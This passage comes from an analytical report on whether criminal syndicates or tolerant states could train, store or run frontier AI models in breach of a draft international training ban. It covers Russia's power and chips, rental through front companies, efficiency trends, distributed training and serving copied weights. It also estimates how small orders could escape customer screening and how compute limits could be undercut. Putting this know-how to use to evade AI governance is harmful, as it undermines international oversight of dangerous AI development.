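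The owner would also have to collect the money from competitors. It couldn't sue anyone who copied the model, so it would probably keep the weights on its own servers and charge for access. Conti's core team most often took 20% of a ransom. If the owner took the same share of the additional revenue, the model would have to bring in an extra $42.5 billion a year, which is 57% to 85% of what the region's syndicates are thought to earn now.

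Selling to the general public would offer a larger market. Many businesses would pay for a model better than anything they could buy legally. A leading model normally loses much of its value within months as better ones appear, but a ban would hold back competitors, so an illegal model might stay ahead for years. However, customers would have to send money to a criminal group for an illegal service, and governments could more easily find the group's bank accounts and customers as the business grew. Drug dealers can sell to millions of people through small cash transactions, but a company that built its software around an illegal model would leave records of using it every day.

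A group that wanted a powerful model for its own sake wouldn't need to make a profit, but it would still have to pay for the site. Hackers took more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*. That would have paid for two-thirds of the 300-megawatt site, although U.S. authorities have since helped freeze, seize or return almost half of the money. The authorities say the thieves were North Korean, and a state that funds a training site can also guard it with its army.

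## Does the argument hold for strong states that tolerate criminals?

Russia is the best-known haven for ransomware groups, and much of what makes frontier training impractical on the Myanmar border doesn't apply there. Russian power plants have a combined capacity of roughly 250 gigawatts, so a gigawatt site would take about 0.4% of that, compared with a third of Myanmar's usable supply. Russia also builds its own nuclear reactors, has plenty of cold air for cooling and trains many good engineers. The state-owned bank Sberbank, one of the country's two main AI developers, is building a data center in Balakovo, where a nuclear plant has four reactors of about a gigawatt each.

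### Power and data centers in Russia

Russia has the electricity, but much of it is far from companies' data centers. About 80% of these centers are in Moscow and St. Petersburg, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* (2026), and the grids there are close to their limits. Alexander Kraynov, head of AI development at the technology company Yandex, says the capacity isn't available. A deputy minister told a conference covered by the Russian news site Realnoe Vremya that Moscow has restricted new connections because it lacks power even for new housing.

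A training site could go elsewhere, because it doesn't need to be near users. Vladimir Putin recently approved a program to build data centers in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing The New York Times. But technicians are scarce in such places and construction is expensive. The technology site CNews reports that Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecom company, expects its next site, of up to 100 megawatts, to cost 100 billion rubles (about $1.3 billion). The company says it needs partners to pay for it. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would cost about $4 billion, apparently not including chips.

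| | Small frontier site, late 2026 | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 300 megawatts | Up to 82 megawatts at Balakovo when finished; 1,200 to 1,800 at all data centers together |
| Accelerators | About 200,000 H100s | About 10,000 graphics processors in March 2025 |
| Money | About $9 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies |

The figure for Balakovo comes from Data Center Map's *Sberbank MegaData Center Balakovo*, the processor count from www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025), and the budget from bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

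### Russia's chips and models

Chips are the largest gap. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Russian company with the money could easily order 10,000 Nvidia chips and have them installed, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), but sanctions ended that. bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta, reports that gray-market imports have fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Counts of smuggled goods are hard to verify, but Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, also complains of a shortage. Russia's own chipmakers hope to reach a level of technology by 2030 that will be about 25 years behind the best.

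China could supply the chips Russia lacks. Sberbank wants Chinese chips for GigaChat, its main model. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR accelerators this year, but Chinese companies are competing for them, and ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because Epoch has no evidence of significant sales abroad. If Beijing decided to supply Russia, a few months of Huawei's production could fill a frontier site. Under the draft agreement, however, Beijing would help enforce the ban.

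Russian developers have partly made up for the shortage by starting from other people's models. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat are built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Yandex says training takes about a tenth as long when it starts from Qwen's weights instead of random ones.

Gref says Russian models are about half a year behind Chinese ones because of a lack of computing capacity, Kommersant reports. He has a product to sell, and independent evidence is less favorable. In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on a Russian-language leaderboard based on users' ratings, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that even on Yandex's own cloud platform, Yandex models handled only 54% of the text that customers processed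 in the first half of 2026, and Chinese models handled most of the rest.

Russia could still break the draft agreement with the chips it already has. Yandex's largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 A100 chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. If the chips did useful work half the time, they would pass the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 47 days. Russia's GigaChat model may already have exceeded that limit. Its developers say DeepSeek-V3 inspired it, and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded the limit.

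Within 11 days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers, Sberbank's Balakovo site and a center serving the social network VKontakte. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports on a T-invariant investigation that found all three of Yandex's supercomputers shut down. The centers drew in outside air for cooling, which carried soot from the fires into the servers. Russia is a capable state, but it failed to protect some of its most valuable computers, whose locations were publicly known.

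Much of Russia's weakness comes from the war and the sanctions, so it may not last. Peace could bring back chips and some of the engineers who left. The economist Aleksei Kiselev is more pessimistic. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), he blames weak property rights and the concentration of power, which would outlast a ceasefire. He points out that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad, including Nebius, a computing company in the Netherlands set up by Yandex's founder. But his argument is about whether private business can flourish, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without secure property rights. A government that cared only about having a frontier model could pay for one at a loss.

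### Iran and North Korea

Iran had roughly 90 gigawatts of generating capacity before its war with the United States this year, but even then summer shortages caused repeated blackouts. No reliable count of its AI chips is public, and sanctions prevent it from buying advanced ones openly. According to Kiselev, members of Iran's elite expropriated many of the successful technology companies that grew up there in the 2010s, so a group that built a training site in the country would have reason to expect the same.

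North Korea's power plants produce about three gigawatts on average, so a gigawatt site would take about a third of the country's electricity. Its chip supply is as restricted and as hard to count as Iran's. Money is less of a problem because its hackers have stolen billions. But the hackers work for the state, so North Korea isn't really tolerating criminals, and any AI it trained would be a government project from the beginning.

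The division is less clear in Iran. In 2024, American agencies said hackers who worked for Iran's government were also helping ransomware gangs in exchange for a share of the ransoms, probably without official approval. A few people with laptops can do this without their employer knowing, but they couldn't run a frontier data center in secret.

### What a state does when it tolerates crime

A state can tolerate a ransomware gang with very little effort. Police don't investigate, prosecutors ignore foreign requests, and courts refuse to extradite. Officials may take bribes or ask for favors, but the state doesn't have to supply anything. It can deny knowing about 87 programmers working from home, or say that the gang's server belonged to a private company with thousands of customers. Foreign governments may not believe this, but they have trouble disproving it.

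A state can tolerate criminals by doing nothing, but a frontier site would need its active help. Russia would have to give the site several hundred megawatts that Yandex can't get, let hundreds of thousands of sanctioned chips through customs, and find air defenses for it. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* quotes an analyst who says Russia doesn't have enough air defense to cover the country. A gang would be asking for things the state can't fully provide to its largest companies.

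Russian authorities also intervene in large computing projects. The interior ministry and the FSB, the main domestic security service, destroyed two of the country's three leading supercomputer companies and kept their founders under investigation for years, according to T-invariant's *Sanity Check* (2024). A decree from August lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. Security services also monitor whether GigaChat's answers conform to "traditional values", one of its developers told The New York Times, according to the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom. It is hard to imagine them overlooking a more powerful model in the hands of criminals.

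### Would it be a crime or a state program?

A frontier training site in Russia would therefore be a state program in practice, regardless of who held the lease. The state would supply the power and protection, could take the model at any time, and would probably have agreed to these terms before construction began.

A strong state might still find a criminal or private front useful. For years Russian officials denied that the state had anything to do with Wagner, a mercenary company that fought in Syria, Ukraine and Africa. In June 2023, after Wagner mutinied, Putin said the state had fully funded it. Few foreign governments had believed the denials, but the denials let them avoid confronting Russia directly when they preferred to.

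A government could also admit that a data center exists and lie about what it is for. Satellite images couldn't disprove a claim that the chips were answering customers' questions for a bank. In Russia, the most believable cover for an illegal training run would be a legal data center belonging to a company like Sberbank, and a gang's involvement would only attract attention.

Small violations are easier for a state to deny. The Chervonenkis supercomputer uses about 0.6 megawatts, no more than a factory or a large office building. If criminals had a machine like that, the authorities could plausibly say they hadn't noticed. Russia could thus shelter criminals who break the draft agreement's limit at a scale far below the frontier, much as it shelters ransomware crews.

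International law also separates the two cases. A state is responsible for a private group's acts if the state directs or controls the group, or later adopts those acts as its own. A state that merely fails to stop the group may be violating a different duty, not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other states. Violating that duty is less serious and usually easier to prove.

Diplomats can more easily end a project that really is criminal, because the host government can close it without admitting anything. In January 2022, the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia lost little by giving up a gang, but a state that had spent $9 billion on its own program would want much more in return for closing it, perhaps sanctions relief or limits on its rivals' AI.

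Sanctions on individuals and front companies can hurt a gang that needs foreign banks and suppliers, but they would do little to a state program. That would require pressure on the government itself, and Western countries have already used much of their leverage against Russia. China would have more left, since it supplies much of the technology Russia still imports.

Force would be the hardest measure to use against a strong state. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A missile strike on a criminals' data center outside Moscow would still be an attack on Russia, which has thousands of warheads. Ukraine's strikes show that drones can reach such sites, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia. Other countries would probably have to rely on sabotage, pressure and bargaining.

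If other governments mistook a state program for a crime, they would send evidence to the people running the program and lose months waiting for an answer. Mistaking a crime for a state program could lead them to threaten a government that could have closed the site with one order, and give it a reason to defend the site.

### Renting a lawful data center through a front

A criminal group might do better to avoid havens and rent chips from a legitimate company in a country with light supervision. Very large sites are no longer limited to the leading AI countries. In Armenia, the company Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. That would be seven times as many chips as all of Russia's data centers had in March 2025. There is no sign that Firebird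 is careless about its customers, but the operator of a similar site elsewhere might be.

Renting removes most of the obstacles described in earlier sections. The landlord provides the power, cooling, repairs and many of the technicians, and the tenant has no building for a militia to seize. Renting is also much cheaper for a single training run. At $2 an hour per H100, a fairly low price in 2025, renting 200,000 of them for three months would cost about $860 million, less than a tenth of the price of a small frontier site. A syndicate the size of Prince Group could have afforded the rental.

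But the chips' owner would have commercial reasons to investigate a customer this large. Few companies rent 200,000 chips at once, and the owner has usually borrowed heavily to buy them, so its lenders want to know who will be paying. An unknown company with no products and several hundred million dollars of unexplained money would stand out. Governments could check every customer of this size without much trouble.

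Smaller orders are harder to screen. Renting a thousand H100s for 12 days, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, would cost about $600,000 at the same price, and many startups and universities place orders like that. Checking a company's registration wouldn't reveal what it planned to train. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Such a rule wouldn't cover a data center with no American cloud company involved. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would monitor how members' large clusters were used, which would catch a front company even if its paperwork was in order.

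This is mostly a problem of knowing one's customers. A haven would help launder the money beforehand and shield the organizers from arrest afterwards, but it wouldn't protect the training run, because the landlord could cut off the tenant in minutes. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recommends judging foreign sites by who operates them, what work they do and what the host country's law allows. These criteria would also distinguish a careless landlord from a complicit one. A careless landlord can improve its checks, but if the landlord is part of the scheme and the government ignores complaints, the country has become a strong haven and the problem again calls for diplomacy.

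## Does cheaper training undo the argument?

Most of the obstacles in the earlier sections grow with the size of the training run. A smaller run needs less power, fewer chips and less money, and it leaves less for a militia to seize. Better algorithms and data also keep reducing the computation needed to train an equally good model. A haven that can't host a frontier run today might therefore be able to train a comparable model in a few years.

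### The moving frontier and a fixed level of capability

A group trying to match the world's best model with a fixed number of chips would normally fall further behind every year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better methods wouldn't close the gap, because the leading developers use them too.

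Matching one particular model, by contrast, takes fewer chips with each improvement in training methods, because the level of capability to reach stays fixed.

If frontier training were halted, legal developers would stay at the level they had reached, and an illegal project could catch up partly by waiting for better methods. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that governments would have to keep lowering the legal limit on computation as methods improved. Clusters too small to monitor would eventually be able to train dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics chip could do so, he writes, limits based on computation would probably become infeasible.

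### What 20 megawatts could train

A site with 20 megawatts, about as much power as Thailand cut off at the Myanmar border, could run about 15,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but a common estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used 25,000 A100s, which together had about half the peak speed of these 15,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 20-megawatt site could do two and a half times as much computation as GPT-4's training run, or a tenth as much as Grok 4's. It would pass the draft agreement's limit in two days.

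The result depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Reason for the value | Effect of a different value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kilowatts per chip | A chip and its share of the server use about 1.2, so this leaves little for cooling | With the usual overhead of 20% to 50%, the site could run only 11,000 to 14,000 chips |
| 16-bit arithmetic | It is the more cautious choice | 8-bit arithmetic could nearly double the total |
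| 40% of peak speed | Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model | A poor team might reach 20%, halving the total |
| 100 days without interruption | The site has steady power and spare chips | Four two-hour blackouts a day would cut the total to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the site had the highest overhead, a poor team and four blackouts a day, it would provide about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than GPT-4's training run used but still well over the draft's limit.

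At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the site would cost about $600 million. If the servers alone used 20 megawatts, it would cost $880 million, based on the estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A buyer of smuggled chips might pay more. Diesel for 100 days would add $12 million. By either estimate, the site would cost less than a tenth as much as the smallest frontier site, so a large syndicate could plausibly pay for it. The Supermicro smuggling case may have involved about six times as many chips as this site would use.

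The case against frontier training in havens is therefore much weaker for a run of this size. A weak haven could supply the power, and some criminals could pay for the run. They would mainly struggle to get 15,000 chips and find people who could use them well.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its successor

Comparing the site with GPT-4 by computation alone understates what it could produce, because training methods have improved since 2023. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is the best-known example. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have needed less than three megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, DeepSeek used a tenth as much computation as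 Meta did for Llama 3, the next best open model.

DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Its report said that this left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. That work can cost more than the run itself. Final training runs account for a minority of spending on computation for research and development, according to a March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Buying the cluster's 2,048 chips at $31,000 each, instead of renting them, would cost about $63 million, and DeepSeek's technical staff might cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If its preparations took a couple of years, a group starting from nothing would thus have to spend well over $100 million, roughly twenty times the published figure.

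DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a successor to DeepSeek-V3, came out in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's did. It scored 65.9 on an index that averages ten tests of AI ability, while GPT-4, trained with about five times as much computation, scored 21.5. Both scores appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a MIRI Technical Governance Team post by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement. The 20-megawatt site could do the computation for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training in about a week, but it would still need DeepSeek's methods and data, and engineers who could use them.

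### How long would a tenfold fall take?

The 20-megawatt site could train a model as good as Grok 4 once the computation needed had fallen tenfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes 1/log₁₀(*g*) years. After further falls, a smaller site would be enough. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 150,000 H100s under the assumptions above, and uses four published estimates of the yearly fall.

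| Yearly fall in required computation | Tenfold fall: 15,000 chips, 20 megawatts | Hundredfold fall: 1,500 chips, 2 megawatts | Thousandfold fall: 150 chips, 0.2 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at a rate of six times a year or faster, the tenfold fall has already happened. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they now use about 80 times as much computation as the 20-megawatt site could perform. If a halt began today, the site could match the best models in roughly the time shown in the hundredfold column, which is between one and four years.

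The site would also become harder to find. If the number of chips needed falls sixfold each year, a run that needs 15,000 chips today would need 1,500 after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could track a cluster of roughly that size.

### Where the estimates come from

The lowest rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and only the pretraining stage. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This means the computation needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to three.

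Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at six times a year. Researchers often can't compare old and new models directly, because old models fail the new tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. The team solved this by fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to a single scale of capability. They then described each model's capability, *C*, with the equation

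*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* the same while *b* rises by that much, ln(*F*) must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means dividing *F* by about six.

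This result is sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of four a year, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of twenty. The overall range is one to fifty. Looking at the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable models, gave a central estimate of nine.

Scher used a simpler method for the two highest rates. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by index score, tracked the least computation anyone had needed to reach each level, and fitted a line through each level's records. For the median level, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his judgment of how informative each level was gave a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60. He doesn't treat either figure as definitive. His overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200.

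One of Scher's levels improved by only about two times a year and another by 30,000. The second figure is misleading because methods didn't improve that much in a week. It came partly from xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level about a week later with far less. But his result doesn't depend on Grok 3 alone. Leaving out both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reduced the weighted average to 44 times, and the median stayed at 16. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also support a fast rate. The newer one came seven and a half months later and performed better with about a tenth of the computation.

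Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped write the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticized the estimate in comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He argued that newer developers are more likely to have trained their models for these particular tests, and that test questions increasingly leak into training data. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. But Shah agreed that a threefold annual fall is too low an estimate for catching up with an existing model. His own forecast for one capability level implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

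Other studies give lower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the price of running open models and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found an improvement of about three times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only 1.6 times, but he held the amount of data and model size fixed, which leaves out some of the ways developers save computation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, attributes much of the improvement to better data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully selected text and with text written by other models. Ho's best guess is now that the rate of improvement is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Ten seems a reasonable middle estimate for a haven that wants to match an existing model, and each tenfold fall would then take one year.

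### Matching a model and surpassing it

The fastest rates all measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone else has reached. A later developer can train on the earlier model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Ho cites, developers kept 97% of a model's abilities with about 3% of the computation used to train the original. The later developer also knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to read how others achieved it.

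A haven project could use these advantages to catch up with the last legal models, but not to go much beyond them. Ho notes that distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing level of capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. During a halt, nobody would legally train a larger model for the project to learn from. The project would have to find improvements itself or rely on whatever research continued elsewhere, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide to how soon it could surpass the frontier.

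Scher and colleagues want a halt in order to prevent AI much more capable than any that exists today, and a gang that reproduced a two-year-old model would still be far from that. But Barnett argues that a model below that level can be dangerous if it can speed up AI research or if someone can modify it to do so. If governments had already allowed such a model, a gang that caught up quickly would be dangerous.

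### Would a halt slow efficiency research?

Researchers need computing power to find better methods, and many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also describes improvements that have little effect or even do harm at small scale and help only in large runs. A halt would make the large tests illegal and leave fewer people doing the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research and engineering staff across the industry has so far grown by about 23% a year.

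Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that much of the past progress also depended on larger training runs. The researchers compared Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other improvements they tested gave the same benefit at every size, and together these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that two changes that help more in larger runs produced 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

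They extrapolated their results to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that reached only about 10¹⁸. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier judged this kind of dependence on size to be negligible, although it used published results instead of experiments. Ho finds the new evidence persuasive but not conclusive. He points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

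If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the thousandfold column in the table is too pessimistic about a halt, because a group with 150 chips wouldn't get the full benefit of methods that work best in large runs. The 20-megawatt site would lose much less of that benefit, because its run would be larger than GPT-4's and could benefit from most of the methods developers have already proved at that scale.

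*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what would happen if computation stopped growing. In the extreme case it models, a better algorithm raises capability only if there is enough computation to use it, so progress eventually stalls. But researchers might then put more effort into getting the most from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore encourage the research most useful to someone trying to evade the limit.

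That is why the draft agreement also restricts research. In the post on countries that stay out, MIRI explains that members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or publish banned work anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research. It expects a rogue state with few chips to need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers past progress almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn published methods.

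*Rosetta Stone* estimates that if computation stayed fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on its scale, compared with 0.55 at the frontier in recent years. That would be a slowdown, but researchers in that scenario would still be free to publish. If a research ban cut the yearly improvement in training efficiency from ten times to three, a tenfold gain would take about two years instead of one. At Gundlach's 1.6 times a year, it would take almost five. Even a fairly effective ban would therefore only delay the problem, and AI systems that could do the research themselves would shorten the delay.

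### Chips and skills

MIRI's other reply is that outsiders couldn't buy new chips and their old ones would wear out. Control over new supply would help, because it would stop a group from replacing its cluster with a much larger one. But existing chips wouldn't wear out fast enough to offset better training methods. At Meta's failure rate, only about 8% of them would develop faults in a year, while the computation needed to train a given model would fall by about two-thirds, even at the lowest rate in the table.

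Barnett thinks governments could track new chips far more easily than those already sold and distributed. Most AI computing power is currently in a fairly small number of large data centers, which would make the chips easier to count. But companies own millions of chips, so even if governments found 99% of them, the remaining 1% could supply many sites with 15,000 each.

A shortage of skills also causes delay. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in how much computation they need for the same capability. If a criminal group were at the bottom of that range and methods became six times more efficient each year, the group would be more than two years behind the best developers, even with the same chips. The study also found that the largest savings were in reaching modest capabilities, where the computation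 required fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the study period. At the frontier, most progress came from more computation. A less skilled team might therefore do quite well at reproducing older models but still be unable to compete with the best developers.

### Training spread over many small sites

A group might also divide a training run among small sites so that none needed 20 megawatts. Barnett and Scher and Thiergart both treat this as a serious problem for an international agreement. Developers have shown that dividing a run can work, but only for runs far smaller than those at the frontier.

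In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion fragments of text, using up to 112 H100s across three continents. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment, so the run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. Someone who cared more about avoiding a large site than about cost could accept that lost computing time.

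Contributors to Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, trained it over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. This took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but half the draft agreement's limit. It is about a hundredth of what the 20-megawatt site could do and a thousandth of Grok 4's run. Distributed training is growing quickly, but these results don't show how well it would work with a hundred times as much computation.

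If a criminal group spread its chips across many sites, no single protector could seize the whole cluster, and one blackout wouldn't have to stop the run. But at 16 chips per site, 15,000 chips would require more than 900 sites, each with power, a good connection and someone to look after the machines. Hundreds of people would know something about the project, which Reuter's work on illegal businesses suggests criminals try hard to avoid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowers and interviews with staff among its six methods for detecting undeclared training.

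Governments could also change the rules for small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting their memory or lowering the number of chips that anyone can own without inspection, although more inspections would be more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how fast groups of chips can send data to the outside, so that they could still run models for users but couldn't train one together efficiently. This limit would work only on chips that inspectors could reach. Governments would have to stop chips from reaching a haven, and a group would need just as many chips to train across 900 sites as at one.

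## What would it take to store, fine-tune and run a copied model in a haven?

A group that starts with a finished model needs storage for the weights and enough hardware to use them, but not the chips that trained it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example for working out how much storage and hardware that takes, because its Chinese developer published both the weights and the specifications. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and a final version in August, under a license that lets anyone use it, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

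The model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's limit. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have to repeat that computation.

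### Storing the weights

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A trillion weights take up one terabyte at 8 bits each, two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

DeepSeek stores most of V4 Pro's weights at 4 bits each and the rest mainly at 8. The preview takes up about 865 gigabytes and the August release about 893, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with a free program. Either version fits on a two-terabyte portable drive and would take about 20 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

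Storing a copied model needs no power, cooling or engineers, and a second copy needs only another drive. A militia that seized one drive would have little leverage over an owner with another copy elsewhere. A haven adds nothing for storing an open-weight model, which people can lawfully keep almost anywhere. It could help someone holding stolen weights, mainly by protecting that person from arrest.

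### Running the model on one server

To run at a useful speed, a model normally needs all its weights in the fast memory attached to the accelerators. V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to separate groups called experts. For each token, a layer uses six of its 384 experts, plus one that it always uses. This takes about 3% of the arithmetic that using every weight would. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

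One server can hold the whole model. Nvidia's B300 server has eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total. Loading the weights leaves about 1.4 terabytes free. The server uses much of that to store intermediate results from each conversation, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token.

The server draws 14.5 kilowatts and weighs 168 kilograms, according to NVIDIA. Its fans need air between 10 and 30 °C, so a site in a hot border town would need air conditioning, but not the liquid cooling of a large training site. Cooling and other overhead would add 20% to 50% to the power draw, for a total of 17 to 22 kilowatts. A diesel generator could supply that with 100 to 130 liters of fuel a day.

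In April, Nvidia's B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a Chinese price of up to $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the American price. Prices outside China may rise too. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes an increase planned for early 2027 to the cost of memory. Under a ban, a haven would probably pay closer to the Chinese price than the American one, although a ban covering most of the world could push the haven's price higher.

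Older chips can also run the model. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, and vLLM lists them as a suitable setup. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so this server has half the computing capacity that the draft agreement would allow without inspection. A B300 server, with the capacity of about 18 H100s, would slightly exceed that allowance. A rule designed to stop training on small clusters would still let people run one of the largest open-weight models on an H200 server without supervision.

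### How many users can one server handle?

The best public tests use coding agents, which are AI systems that work through programming tasks by reading files and writing and running code. In one test, eight B300s served 384 agents at once, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The B300s had enough memory for about 43 million tokens of work in progress, or about 110,000 per agent. In another test, with 196 agents, eight B200s, an earlier version with less memory, had room for 22 million tokens.

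The H200 does much worse. Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per H200, or about 11 for an eight-chip server, against 57.5 per chip for a rack of 72 GB300s, a close relative of the B300. These figures come from a benchmark that requires a minimum speed for each agent, which Nvidia gives as 30 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) gives it as 20. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, whereas Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, set up the H200s and cautions that better settings could improve their results. Even so, the difference is large enough to affect a haven that can get only old chips.

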